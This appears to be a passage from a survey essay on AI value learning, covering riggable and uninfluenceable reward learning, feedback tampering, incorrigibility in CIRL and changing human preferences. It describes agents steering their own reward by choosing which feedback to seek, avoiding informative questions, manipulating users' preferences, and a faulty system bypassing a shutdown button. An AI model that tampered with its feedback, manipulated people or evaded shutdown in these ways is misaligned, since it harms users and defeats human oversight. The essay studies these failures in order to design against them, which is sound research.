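Demski and Garrabrant call the missing piece a stable pointer to value, a way of referring to people's values that doesn't encourage the agent to tamper with those values. They think the source of the feedback matters a great deal. If people in one situation rate a different situation, the agent can still learn correct values when some of the feedback is corrupt. Hibbard uses a similar idea when he sets separate dates for the judges and the outcomes.

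### An argument about chocolate bars

An agent clever enough to understand people could still pursue a distorted version of what they want. Armstrong's post *Learning values versus learning knowledge* explains how, using chocolate bars as an example. An AI that deals with people will learn quite accurately what they mean by "chocolate bar", because accuracy is useful to it. But if its designers program it to create chocolate bars and leave it to learn the definition, a loose definition makes its task easier. Armstrong expects it to end up with two concepts, an easy one that it pursues and an accurate one that it uses for everything else.

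One reader objected that Armstrong had rigged the example by leaving the definition incomplete, since all definitions are incomplete and people usually cope well with them. Another asked why anyone would separate a system's goals from the knowledge it keeps updating. A defender of the post answered that connecting the two isn't enough, because the words in the goal must also come to mean what the designers intend. The designers have to write the goal before the AI understands any language, the defender said, and every specific proposal for coding this kind of learning had shown such flaws.

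Someone then suggested a better goal of making things that as many people as possible understand to be chocolate bars, or things that the programmer most likely understood by the term. The reply was that this only swaps one natural-language phrase for another. That is true, but the first version gives the agent a reason to change what the public understands by the word, which it can do, whereas it can't change what the programmer understood in the past.

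Another commenter generalised this point, arguing that the agent has no incentive to manipulate the true utility function if that function is a historical fact outside the agent's future. The response was that one form of counterfactual reasoning aims at this, but most proposals for value learning don't achieve it.

The same commenter offered an alternative that needs no such fact. The agent can act on its current estimate of people's preferences, which include preferences about the agent itself, such as the wish that it keep learning. It would then keep asking questions because people want it to. This works only if the wish is strong enough to outweigh whatever people today dislike about the changes an update would bring. The agent must also have noticed the wish, and if its first estimate of people's preferences is poor, it may miss the preference that would have led it to improve the estimate.

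### Two conditions on learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, made the idea of a settled fact precise. In their paper, a reward function *R* gives a number to each complete history *h*, one that runs from start to finish. A learning process ρ says how probable each reward function is after a given history. The agent picks a policy π to maximise

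sum over *h* of *P*(*h* | π, ξ) · [sum over *R* of *P*(*R* | *h*, ρ) · *R*(*h*)]

where ξ is its prior over the environments it might be in. The policy affects which histories are likely, and through them which reward function the agent ends up with. If some reward functions are easier to satisfy than others, the agent may choose its policy for that reason.

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *uninfluenceable* if the environment alone determines the right reward function. Formally, there must be a rule η that assigns probabilities to reward functions in each environment μ, such that for every *R* and every complete history *h*

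*P*(*R* | *h*, ρ) = sum over μ of *P*(*R* | η, μ) · *P*(μ | *h*, ξ)

The agent's actions can help it discover which environment it is in, and they affect its values in no other way.

A learning process is *unriggable* if the agent can't shift it on average. Let *e*(*h*) be the average of the reward functions, weighted by their probabilities after history *h*. Then, starting from any partial history *h*ₘ, the sum

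sum over *h* of *P*(*h* | *h*ₘ, π, ξ) · *e*(*h*)

must be the same for every policy π. This is close to the condition that Armstrong had earlier called conservation of expected ethics.

Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. An agent can choose which evidence to collect, but it can't expect any policy to raise its belief in a particular environment, because the possible increases and decreases in that belief average out to zero. In an uninfluenceable process, the agent's values depend only on its beliefs about the environment, so it can't expect to shift its values either.

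The paper's running example is a child who will become either a banker or a doctor and asks one parent which to choose. Whatever that parent says settles the matter for the child. Banking is the easier route to reward. A successful banker gets 10 by the banker's reward function, while a successful doctor gets only 1 by the doctor's. The child's learning process is always the same, but its properties depend on what the child expects the parents to say:

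| What the child expects | Property of the learning process |
|---|---|
| The parents agree, and "banker" and "doctor" are equally likely | uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, whatever the other says | unriggable, but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | riggable |

If the parents agree, the child learns the same fact by asking either one. If the child knows that they disagree, it chooses its career by choosing whom to ask, and learns nothing from the answer.

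When the answers are independent, each parent says "banker" half the time, so the child can't make either career more likely by choosing which parent to ask. But in the environment where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", asking the mother makes the child certain that banking is right, while asking the father makes it certain that medicine is right. No rule η can make both careers certain in the same environment, so the process is influenceable.

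Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If the set of possible environments is large enough, then for any unriggable process one can construct an uninfluenceable process with the same average reward functions. The agent's best behaviour is the same under both. However, the constructed process can produce strange values. In the example with independent answers, if both parents would say "banker", it assigns the child one and a half times the banker's reward function minus half the doctor's.

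### Steering, pointless questions and refusing to ask

An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to be rewarded for losing instead. Either way, there is an even chance that it will be rewarded for a white win, so the process is unriggable. The agent chooses the reversal because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. This resembles the loophole in Armstrong's 2015 paper, where an agent could leave the average probabilities unchanged and still arrange to value whatever was easy. By the converse theorem, some uninfluenceable process would also lead an agent to lose on purpose, so making values a fact the agent cannot influence doesn't guarantee that those values are sensible.

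If a process is riggable, the agent may choose an action that is worse by every reward function it is considering. Suppose asking the mother lowers the child's reward by 1 whichever career is right. The child knows she will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". The child still asks her, because the reward as a banker would be 10 − 1 = 9, compared with 1 as a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes a choice that is certain to be worse by every candidate function. They also prove that for any riggable process, some relabelling of its reward functions leads the agent to make such a choice.

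They tested this with small programs trained by Q-learning, a thousand times for each set-up. The agent moves around a grid of twelve squares, where the money and the stethoscope are each one step from the start, the father is one step away and the mother two. Each step costs 0.1. An ordinary learner can change its mind about its career only by visiting a parent. A counterfactual learner adopts whatever the mother would tell it if it went to her. The researchers treated her answer as correct and scored both agents by it:

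| What the agent expects | What the ordinary learner does | Its score by its own reckoning | Its score by the mother's answer | Score of the counterfactual learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says "banker", father says "doctor" | asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say "doctor" | asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each answer is equally likely and independent | asks the father, who is closer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

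When the ordinary learner knows that the mother will say "banker", it makes a pointless trip to hear her say it. When it knows that both parents will say "doctor", it avoids them, because its reward function stays half banker and half doctor until it asks, and the money is worth 5 to it. A companion could similarly predict that the woman no longer likes late nights and avoid raising the subject. The grid is tiny and the researchers designed the reward functions to produce such conflicts, so the results show that these failures can occur in trained agents, but not how common they would be.

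Armstrong and colleagues point out that one can't tell from an agent's overall reward whether its learning process is riggable, so their definitions apply to the learning process and leave open whether the reward is a good one. Suppose the companion's single, permanent reward function is the woman's approval at each moment. It has nothing to learn about its values, so its learning is trivially uninfluenceable, but it will still give her the drug. Meeting the definitions protects her only if the candidate reward functions measure her life by a standard that the drug can't change.

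### Feedback the user would have given

Armstrong and colleagues give a method for making any learning process uninfluenceable and explain it using a reward function written on paper in an envelope. If an agent must maximise the reward that someone wrote down an hour ago, it cannot change that reward. If it must maximise whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write its own. If it must maximise what someone would have written an hour from now if nobody had switched the agent on, it again cannot change the reward. The agent can still slip a note into the envelope, but it learns nothing from the note about what would otherwise have been there.

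In the general version, the designers choose a default policy π, and the agent works out what it would have learned by following it:

*P*(*R* | η, μ) = sum over *h* of *P*(*h* | π, μ) · *P*(*R* | *h*, ρ)

The agent takes its values from the histories that the default policy would have produced, but it doesn't have to follow that policy. In the grid experiment, the default policy was to walk to the mother, so her answer counted as correct. If the designers had chosen walking to the father, his answer would have counted instead. The recipe stops the agent from choosing its own standard and leaves that choice to whoever writes the default policy.

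Everitt and colleagues apply this remedy, and a simpler one they call direct learning, to agents that learn from user feedback. A direct learner assumes that the user has an intended reward function and treats each piece of feedback as evidence about it. It has no reward function that the user could overwrite. In the grid with rocks and diamonds, a direct learner that trusts the user goes to the user as soon as possible, learns that diamonds are the goal and collects them. A learner that uses the counterfactual remedy also collects diamonds, because it predicts that the user would have corrected its reward function if it had gone to the user and stayed there.

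In both designs, the only reason the agent can have to affect the feedback is to make it more informative. For direct learning, this conclusion rests on three assumptions:

1. The feedback affects the world only through what the agent does with it.
2. The feedback tells the agent nothing about how the world works, only about the intended reward function.
3. The reward doesn't depend on the feedback itself.

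A companion whose reward is the woman's expressed approval violates the last assumption. The assumption that feedback has no direct effect on the world is also doubtful when people give the feedback, because telling her companion that she hates her flat may prompt the woman to look for a new flat.

Even a motive to get better information can lead to harm. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user to learn more about their preferences. The woman might have good reasons to keep some things private, and a companion that aims only to know her values accurately would have to learn that she values this privacy too.

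The two remedies require different knowledge. A direct learner can't observe the intended reward function, so it can't learn from experience how feedback relates to it. The designers have to specify that relation. They may assume that people mostly act to get what they want and sometimes make mistakes, but this describes feedback badly once the agent has tampered with it. The counterfactual learner avoids this problem if it can learn how users give feedback and if they would give it the same way in the imagined world, because it can then estimate what they would have said. Either calculation can require a great deal of computation.

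Unlike the agent that leaves future updates out of its plans, both designs can prepare for new values, but both may ignore a real correction. A direct learner ignores feedback it judges uninformative, and a counterfactual learner ignores a correction the user wouldn't have made under the default policy.

### When the model of the person is wrong

The best-known form of direct learning is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016. A human and an AI system work towards the same reward, but only the human knows the parameter θ that determines it. The system infers θ from what the human does. The human's instructions, including an instruction to shut down, carry information about what is worth doing, so while the system is unsure of θ, it has a reason to follow them without a separate rule telling it to obey.

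*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) examines what happens if the system's model of the reward contains an error. In one example, a system can take a safe action worth 1 or pursue a plan worth 2 − 52θ. The human knows whether θ is 0 or 1, which are equally likely, so the plan is worth either 2 or −50. In one system out of ten, a programming error has changed the minus sign to a plus. In that system's model, the plan is worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than the safe action is worth, so nothing the human can tell the system about θ will change its choice.

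This system pursues the plan even when θ is 1 and the human has told it not to. That happens in 5 per cent of cases, with a loss of 50 each time, or 2.5 on average. The human can never gain more than 2, so the arrangement is not worthwhile on average, however the human gives instructions.

A shutdown button doesn't help if the system uses the same faulty reasoning to decide whether to obey it. Hard-coding the system to obey does help, and the human can then get at least 0.9 on average. But if the faulty system can bypass the point where the human can press the button, it does. Giving the system a large reward for shutting down makes correct systems shut down too, so nobody gains anything. Carey also tried an indifference reward, which worked or failed depending on whether the system slightly lost or slightly gained by avoiding the button.

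These examples are consistent with the earlier theorems, which assume that the system draws the correct conclusions about θ from what it sees. A system with a wrong model may never do so, however much evidence it collects. Carey adds that a faulty prior or discount rate could cause the same problem. His numbers are invented, so they don't show how often such errors occur, but the companion could plausibly fail in this way. If its designers had taught it that complaints are a sign of affection, it would take every complaint from the woman as encouragement.

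One proposed safeguard has the system follow orders for a trial period and check whether its model predicts them. If the model doesn't, the system keeps following orders from then on. Carey objects that this check could miss an error elsewhere in the system. For example, the system might confuse a good action with a bad one and always perform the bad one when it means to perform either. The companion might predict perfectly that the woman will ask for dinner out but be unable to tell a quiet restaurant from a noisy one.

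### What a settled fact does to changing values

In Carey's definition, the human's reward parameter is static, and Everitt and colleagues likewise assume a single intended task that doesn't change. These simplifications are reasonable for a task like moving diamonds around a grid, but Hibbard wanted the agent to follow people whose values change over decades.

A learner that assumes fixed values misreads evidence that they have changed. Suppose the companion believes that the woman has always been either a late-night person or a quiet-evening person, and that she sometimes chooses against her type. It starts out considering the two types equally likely, then sees her choose a hundred late nights. If she then changes, she has to choose a hundred quiet evenings before it considers the types equally likely again, because it treats her old and new choices as equally good evidence about a single,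 unchanging type.

The designers could make the settled fact more complicated, such as a timetable in which she prefers late nights until about thirty and quiet evenings after that. The companion could learn the timetable as it would any other fact, and its plans would follow her changing tastes. But her tastes at thirty-five depend partly on what happens to her before then, including what the companion does. If the fact includes the effects of the companion's actions, the companion can influence it again. The designers therefore have to specify which version of the woman determines the fact.

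The designers could choose her values at the start. Evidence about these is the easiest to find, because she is there to be asked, and nothing the companion does later can alter what she wanted at twenty-five. But the designers then give up the evolving standard. At thirty-five she gets the late nights she used to like, and if she complains, the companion learns only that she has changed, which doesn't affect its goal. Like the agent that judges everything by people at one date, it also has a reason to keep her as she was.

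The designers could instead choose the values she would hold after reflection, with better information and time to think. These can be regarded as a fact about her now, since they depend on how she would respond to certain arguments and experiences. This choice allows for mistakes, and it could include much of what she would otherwise learn only by growing older. But nobody observes the values she would reach, so the designers have to specify how her actual words and choices bear on them. This makes the agent vulnerable to Carey's problem. If it is confident that she would come to love the flat above the bar, it can dismiss her protests as insufficiently considered. The designers also have to specify how long the reflection lasts, whom she talks to and other conditions, which may affect her conclusions. And some values may come only from living a life, so a woman of twenty-five might think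 carefully for a year without finding out what she will want at thirty-five.

A third possibility is to use her values as they would have developed without the companion. This allows for ordinary change, so if she would have tired of late nights anyway, the companion adapts. It gains nothing by speeding up or preventing that change, because its actions don't affect the values she would have had without it. Because Hibbard's filter lacked this comparison, it penalised an agent when a woman came to like her flat more with age. Carroll and colleagues discuss objectives based on natural preference change, which use a similar comparison.

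In return, the designers give up having the companion serve any values she gains through it, including changes she is glad of. Suppose it suggests a music class and she falls in love with concerts. She would never have taken the class without the companion, so it keeps planning for the woman she would have been, who finds concerts dull. It may even have a reason to discourage her new interest, if that would make her easier to serve by the imagined woman's standards. Over the years the two women's lives diverge, with different friends and perhaps different cities, and the imagined woman's values become harder to estimate. The imagined woman might also have died young in an accident that the companion prevented, in which case she would have no values at thirty-five to serve.

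"Without the companion" also needs a definition. Everitt and colleagues want a default policy that influences the user as little as possible. A companion that is switched off collects no feedback, while one that asks her a question every evening might change how she thinks about her life. The imagined world without the system may differ little from the real one if the system is on a single phone, but could differ in almost every respect if most of humanity talks to it every day.

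The designers must choose a version before they know how it will turn out. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers who want an uninfluenceable process must work out a great deal rigorously in advance. They suggest looking for processes that are almost unriggable but easier to specify and change.

Everitt and colleagues propose a way for designers to change course later. The agent learns its reward function by an uninfluenceable process but plans as if that process will never be replaced, so it has no reason to prevent a replacement. If the learning goes wrong, the designers can substitute a process that always returns the current reward function, then update that function by hand. The woman could therefore tell her companion to stop serving the person she would have been and listen to her instead.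 The companion wouldn't resist, but it wouldn't have prepared for her decision either, and by then it might have spent ten years discouraging her from going to concerts.

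## Which preferences to serve when preferences change

Even if a companion treats the woman's values as a settled fact, its designers still have to choose which version of her those values belong to. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of making this choice and find a fault in each. They assume that the system already knows how people's preferences change and what each version of a person would want, so better data would not remove the faults.

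### A decision process with changing rewards

AI researchers usually describe an agent's task as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one reward function that scores each step. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total. Carroll and colleagues let the reward function change as well. Their dynamic reward Markov decision process has five parts:

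(*S*, Θ, *A*, *T*, *R*)

*S* is the set of possible states of the world, *A* is the set of actions the agent can take, and Θ is the set of cognitive states the person might be in. *R*(θ; *s*, *a*, *s*′) is the reward that a person in cognitive state θ gives to the step from *s* to *s*′ by action *a*. *T*(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*) is the probability that action *a*, taken in state *s* when the person is in cognitive state θ, leads to both *s*′ and θ′. A single action by the companion can therefore move the woman to a quiet street and make her like quiet streets.

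A cognitive state includes a person's preferences, beliefs, moods, hunger and anything else that affects how they would rate a step. Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function at a given time as whatever the best available learning method would infer from them at that time, and existing methods can't separate a preference from a craving or a mistake. They doubt that researchers will ever find a "true" reward function behind these changing ones, because that would require either a method that corrects for every human bias or feedback given in an ideal frame of mind that nobody is ever in.

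A person's preferences in any cognitive state can be used to score any step, including steps the person takes in a different state. Hibbard also allows this by dating judges and outcomes separately, but his judges are people at some point in the actual history. Θ also includes versions of a person who never come about. It's enough that some policy could produce them. Carroll and colleagues call such versions reachable.

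If no single policy is best by every reachable reward function, the case is *normatively ambiguous*. Bob, the man whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist, is an example. His ratings are as follows:

| | Do nothing | Show him a conspiracy theory |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a believer | −100 | 100 |

Showing Bob a conspiracy theory makes him a believer on the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his original views. Before he believes, Bob wants the system never to show him this material, even if he came to believe it, but once he believes, he wants the system always to show it, even if he stopped believing. If the system adds up the ratings he gives at each step, showing him the material produces a higher total than doing nothing from the third step on.

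Bob could make exposure the worse option over a thousand steps by rating the first exposure below −89,900. But if Bob can adjust his ratings to get the result he wants, so can the believer, who would raise his own in response, and the two could keep adjusting forever. Hibbard's fixed scale from 0 to 1 rules this out.

### Influence compared with doing nothing

Whether a system influenced someone depends on what would have happened otherwise. Carroll and colleagues assume that the system could follow an *inaction policy*, which does nothing at every step. The *natural reward evolution* is the set of paths that the person's cognitive state might take under this policy, with a probability for each. A policy influences the person if it changes any of these probabilities. An objective creates an *influence incentive* if every optimal policy for that objective influences the person.

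By this definition, the companion influences the woman if it keeps her a night owl when her tastes would otherwise have changed, but not if she tires of a noisy flat exactly as she would have without the companion.

The definition of an influence incentive is deliberately broad. Suppose designers reward an agent only for acting as randomly as possible, and its random actions happen to change people's preferences. Carroll and colleagues would say the objective creates an influence incentive, even though the agent gains nothing from the change. Everitt and colleagues would instead treat the change as a side effect. Carroll and colleagues include side effects because they doubt that these are usually harmless when people are involved.

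### Derek the poet

An agent that judges everything by the preferences people started with can still have reason to change those preferences. Carroll and colleagues give an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He never gets round to it, but his AI assistant could motivate him. Once he lives as a poet, he dislikes it and rates his life −10 at every step.

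An assistant that serves Derek's original wish will make him a poet and keep encouraging him for as long as it runs. By his original standard, this is a success. The assistant could satisfy his old preferences only by putting him in a situation that changed them, though changing them was not its aim. Carroll and colleagues point out that the assistant would make the same choice however low the later ratings were.

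In another example, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day but wants to drink two. He rates his situation −1. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so the system makes him anxious about dehydration until he aims for three. He now drinks two, which his earlier self rates 0, the best possible result. But he misses his new target and worries about it, and he now rates his situation −5.

The more familiar danger of serving original wishes is *reward lock-in*. If Bob already believes conspiracy theories when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him believing them. Even if he recovers and no longer wants to see them, it will show him more until he believes them again. Relearning his preferences every month might not help, because each month the system would find that he still believes the theories and wants to keep believing them.

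Carroll and colleagues discuss a cooking game that shows both sides of Hibbard's dilemma. A person and a robot make onion soup. Each soup needs three onions and one plate, and earns 25 points. The person also gets up to one point for each onion or plate delivered, depending on how much they enjoy that job, and doing a job makes them enjoy it more. A soup is therefore worth 26 points to someone who enjoys only serving and 28 to someone who enjoys only handling onions.

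Suppose the player at first enjoys only serving soup. A robot that maximises the player's enjoyment at each moment has a reason to block the plates until the player starts carrying onions and learns to like it. If the robot instead tries to satisfy the player's original tastes, it has a reason to keep the player away from onions, even when carrying one would help make the soup, because the player might start to enjoy carrying them.

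### Eight objectives

In the following table, the agent acts for *n* steps, numbered from *t* = 0. The person's cognitive state is θₜ just before step *t* and θₙ at the end. The reward for step *t*, evaluated in state θ, is *r*ₜ(θ), and *p*ₜ(θ) is the probability that the person would be in state θ at step *t* if the agent did nothing.

| Objective | What the agent maximises | Motive | Weakness | Nearest choice of Hibbard's |
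|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σₜ *r*ₜ(θₜ) | Whoever lives through a moment should judge it | Making people easier to please often pays | Moving date |
| Final reward | Σₜ *r*ₜ(θₙ) | People judge better in hindsight | Only the last judge counts, and the agent can shape that judge | None |
| Initial reward | Σₜ *r*ₜ(θ₀) | An agent that ignores later changes should have no reason to cause them | Lock-in, or a life that the later person hates | Common date |
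| Natural shifts reward | Σₜ Σ_θ *p*ₜ(θ) · *r*ₜ(θ) | People change anyway, so the standard should follow the changes they would have gone through | Gives up on improving on those changes, and can still cause harmful influence | None |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σₜ *r*ₜ(θₜ), using only policies that leave the natural reward evolution as it was | Real-time reward is reasonable once influence is impossible | May allow little except inaction | Filter, with a baseline added |
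| Myopic reward | *r*ₜ(θₜ), for the present step only | An agent that ignores the future can't plan to exploit changed preferences | Some influence pays at once, and the agent is less capable | None |
| Privileged reward | Σₜ *r*ₜ(θ′), for one chosen θ′ | Some version of the person has the right values | Somebody has to choose θ′, and serving it can still change people | None |
| ParetoUD | No sum: a policy that no θ ranks below inaction, and that no other such policy improves on for one θ without loss to another | Influence is acceptable if every version of the person gains | Often allows only inaction | None |

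Real-time reward closely matches the utility function that Hibbard wrote for an agent that plans ahead, in which people as they are just before each step rate that step. It matches his self-modeling agent less well, because people as they are just before an action judge everything that follows it. This is more like initial reward with a new starting point at every step. Carroll and colleagues also consider this variant, and note that it is essentially the agent in Everitt and colleagues' work that leaves future updates out of its plans. However, that agent plans as if its later actions will serve today's judge, whereas Hibbard's scores come from what the agent actually did next.

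Initial reward resembles Hibbard's common date only until the designers move the date. His agent then serves people as they are after the move, including any it has altered, while an agent with initial reward keeps serving θ₀ until the end.

The constraint on real-time reward has the same purpose as Hibbard's filter, which tests whether later people rate the actual outcomes higher than earlier people did. The constraint instead compares the whole course of a person's cognitive states with the course they would have taken if the companion had done nothing. It therefore allows the companion to find the woman a flat that she comes to like more with age, which the filter penalises. It forbids secretly turning her against her friends and keeping her a night owl, both of which pass the filter. But it also forbids suggesting a music class that changes her tastes, however much she wanted them to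 change.

Natural shifts reward judges outcomes by the preferences the woman would have had without the companion, but it doesn't forbid the companion from changing her. Derek would have kept his ambition to be a poet if the assistant had done nothing, so the assistant makes him a poet and keeps him at it. The ratings come from the preferences he would have had, even though the actual Derek has to live that life.

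Final reward fails with Bob even over a single step, because the system can make him a believer by exposing him and then be judged by his new views. Carroll and colleagues compare this to training a language model on people's ratings of its answers, since people rate an answer after it may already have persuaded or flattered them.

### Long horizons and short ones

How far ahead the agent looks also affects whether it gains by influencing a person. A theorem by Carroll and colleagues shows that, over a long enough horizon, the agent gains by permanently switching the person to preferences with a higher long-run average reward. The theorem covers only cases without chance events, and Bob's case falls just outside it because he can switch back. In the proof, the agent takes the shortest route to a situation where it can make the switch, makes it, and then acts optimally under the person's new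 preferences.

The horizon may have to be very long for an agent to gain from altering someone. If the agent loses 10,000 points by altering a person who then gives it 0.1 more points per step, it comes out ahead only after 100,000 steps.

The average compares ratings from different judges, which can lead an agent to act against all of them. In one of the paper's examples, a person rates inaction 5 and influence 0. Once influenced, the same person rates inaction 25 and influence 20. Both versions of the person prefer inaction by 5 points. But an agent that maximises real-time reward over three steps influences the person twice and then stops, because this earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, compared with 15 for doing nothing throughout. The total is higher only because the influenced version rates both actions higher.

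Defenders of real-time reward might answer that the influenced person is really better off. Carroll and colleagues would leave that judgement to the person, whose two selves agree in this case. This seems right if a learning method produces the numbers, because the method may be unable to put the two selves on a common scale.

A designer could respond by making the agent plan only a short way ahead. This removes any influence that takes longer than the horizon to carry out, and it can make slower gains not worth pursuing. But the agent also ignores delayed harm, which is why the recommender that considers only one step serves clickbait. With a longer horizon, it accounts for the lower rewards that disillusioned users give, and serves ordinary news except at the last step, when there are no later rewards to lose. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube tried longer horizons partly to avoid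 clickbait, but add that a longer horizon might also let a recommender learn how to make people addicted.

Adjusting the horizon may be unsafe in either direction. In another example, inaction earns 1 point a step. Influence loses 10 points on each of the first two steps, then earns 9 on the third, and its reward falls by a point each step after that. Over five steps influence totals 4 points, against 5 for inaction. Influence earns more at every horizon from six steps to fifteen, but at sixteen it totals 15, against 16 for inaction. Designers who tested this agent at horizons of five and twenty steps would find no incentive to influence anyone.

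It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system optimises. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose each video separately by predicting how long the user would go on watching in that session. That time depends partly on later recommendations, so this method can optimise over more than one step even though it looks like one-step optimisation. Carroll and colleagues show that if engineers repeatedly retrain such a system on the data it produces, and its predictions become accurate enough, it converges on the policy that an agent planning for total watching time would choose. Real recommenders meet these conditions only roughly.

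Changing the horizon does not help with every objective either. With initial reward or natural shifts reward, the recommender keeps serving clickbait however far it looks ahead, because the user who supplies the ratings has never become disillusioned.

### Giving every version of a person a veto

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, accepts influence that every version of the person would welcome. The letters UD stand for *unambiguous desirability*. A policy π has this property if, for every reachable θ,

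*EU*(θ, π) ≥ *EU*(θ, inaction)

where *EU*(θ, π) is the expected total reward of following π, with θ judging every step. Inaction always passes, because it is as good as itself. To avoid settling for inaction when something better exists, the agent must choose a policy that no other passing policy improves on for one θ without making it worse for another.

Suppose Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The system can encourage either choice or leave Taylor stuck. The future cook would prefer cooking and the future teacher would prefer teaching, but both would rather have the other career than stay stuck. ParetoUD therefore allows the system to encourage either career, but doesn't determine which. Because it doesn't need to compare the cook's ratings with the teacher's, it is less vulnerable than real-time reward to a version of the person who rates everything highly.

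Philosophers have discussed a similar test for "nudges", small interventions that steer people's choices. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if the person judges afterwards that it made them better off. Richard Pettigrew objected that the nudge may have manipulated that judgement, and suggested that the person should approve of the nudge both before and after it. Carroll and colleagues say that unambiguous desirability generalises Pettigrew's test to long series of actions.

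With Bob, only inaction passes. Bob as he is now scores inaction at 30 over three steps. A single exposure on the last step lowers his total to 10 + 10 − 100 = −80, and any other exposure lowers it by just as much. That is the right result for Bob, but similar disagreements between a person's possible selves can rule out useful help.

The requirement also gets stricter as a system becomes better at changing people. Every version of the woman that some policy could produce has a veto, even if the companion would never follow that policy. If the companion could persuade her that music is a waste of time, that version of her has a veto over the music class. A companion that couldn't persuade her of this could suggest the class. It seems odd that an ability the companion never uses should stop it from helping, but leaving such versions out would mean deciding which of her possible selves should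 have a veto.

ParetoUD can also be too permissive. It makes Charlie anxious about how much water he drinks. Every version of Charlie, whether he aims for two, three or four units a day, would rather drink two than one, so none of them vetoes the plan. The harm of becoming anxious doesn't count, because each version judges the whole plan from a cognitive state that stays the same throughout. Real-time reward, which does so badly with Bob, doesn't make Charlie anxious, because it would count the −5 for his anxiety.

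### Bob's numbers with a different story

Diana is tired. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out or do nothing. While tired, she rates a nudge −100 and being left alone 10. A nudge gives her energy, and she then rates nudges 100 and being left alone −100. If the trainer stops nudging her, she becomes tired again.

Diana's numbers and the effects of the actions are the same as in Bob's case. But many people who want the system to leave Bob alone would want the trainer to nudge Diana, perhaps because they think the energetic Diana better represents who she wants to be. Others would call the nudge paternalistic. Carroll and colleagues don't insist on either view, but they argue that if the right answer is to leave Bob alone and nudge Diana, no rule based only on the numbers and the effects of actions can give it, because those are the same in both cases.

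Hibbard's filter is a rule of this kind. In both stories the later ratings are higher, so the filter would give a 0 to both the first nudge and the first conspiracy theory. Any of his three conditions would give the same result.

One reply is that the numbers are incomplete. While still on the couch, Diana may wish she enjoyed exercise, whereas Bob has no wish to become a believer. Carroll and colleagues accept that their reward functions can express such wishes only indirectly, and suggest letting people rate the change from one cognitive state to another. These ratings would distinguish Diana's case from Bob's if she has the wish, and they would let Charlie object to becoming anxious. But the designers would still have to decide whose view of the change counts, since Bob, once a believer, may be as pleased with his change as Diana is with hers. Accounts of legitimate change are based instead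 on how the change came about, which is also missing from the numbers.

Designers building a personal trainer could choose an objective to suit that purpose. But a social network's recommender can affect people's hobbies, travel plans and politics, and one objective has to deal with all of these. Even if the designers could say what would be right in each case, they might learn nearly identical reward functions for cases that call for opposite treatment.

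### When there is no world without the system

Natural shifts reward, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD all need a baseline, an account of what would happen if the system did nothing. Even a single product has several possible baselines. Researchers who study social media have compared recommenders with a chronological feed, with random recommendations, and with no platform at all. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction, a choice they admit is somewhat arbitrary.

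A baseline can also miss influence that many systems exert together. Suppose a hundred recommenders all push their users towards the same opinion, and any ninety-nine of them would be enough to persuade those users. Switching one off changes nobody's opinion, so each recommender passes the test when checked alone. Detecting the influence would require comparing the present world with one that had none of the recommenders.

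In online discussions of advanced AI, some critics have argued that this larger comparison may be meaningless. If AI systems teach children, develop medicines and produce much of what people read, people's values develop in a society that could not exist without AI. The question of what that same society would value without AI is then about an impossible situation.

The critics consider several substitutes. One is the values of a humanity that had banned AI, but a humanity willing to do that would probably be more cautious than ours in other ways. Another is the values people would have if AI systems tried not to influence those values, but a system that does anything important will affect them somehow, and its designers would have to choose which effects to allow. A third is people's values from just before the arrival of very powerful AI. There would be plenty of evidence about those, but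 people at that time would have had little experience of later technologies, so their opinions about them would be poorly informed.

Future preferences are also hard to predict, because small differences in a culture can grow into large ones, as they do in the weather. A more powerful AI would predict them better, but it would also have changed more of the world.

Some participants reply that an AI aligned with human values would notice if those values were drifting somewhere terrible, and would prevent it. That depends on the AI's objective, because an AI that serves the values people hold at the time has no reason to prefer those of an earlier generation. Others would hold people's basic values fixed and let only their beliefs about the world change. This amounts to using initial reward for a whole civilisation, and it carries the same danger of lock-in. It also requires a clear line between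 basic values and the rest, which few people could draw even for themselves.

Agreement at every step doesn't solve the problem either. Each generation might approve of the next change both before and after it, so every change would pass Pettigrew's test, yet the eventual result might horrify the first generation. Unambiguous desirability would give the first generation a veto over the whole sequence, but using it would require knowing what that generation would have had under inaction.

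Carroll and colleagues say that designers should be even more careful about influence where inaction is especially hard to define. The advice is sensible but doesn't supply the missing comparison. The objection is weaker for limited questions. Even in a society full of AI, the companion's makers could usefully estimate what a suggestion about a music class changed by comparing women who received it with similar women who didn't.

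The framework can also describe a society, with θ standing for the combined preferences of its members, and the same incentives appear at that scale. David Parkes and Ariel Procaccia proposed a method for making a series of collective decisions as preferences change. Carroll and colleagues think the best policy under this proposal might begin with actions that everyone dislikes, if those actions would lead people to agree later. Hibbard's average over a whole population could reward an agent that plans ahead for doing the same.

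In *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, Tzeng and Dignum (2025) also argue against fixed objectives. They want AI systems to follow human values as those values change, for instance by giving more weight to sustainability as public concern about the environment grows. If AI systems had helped produce that concern, they would partly be following their own influence, which is the problem with real-time reward.

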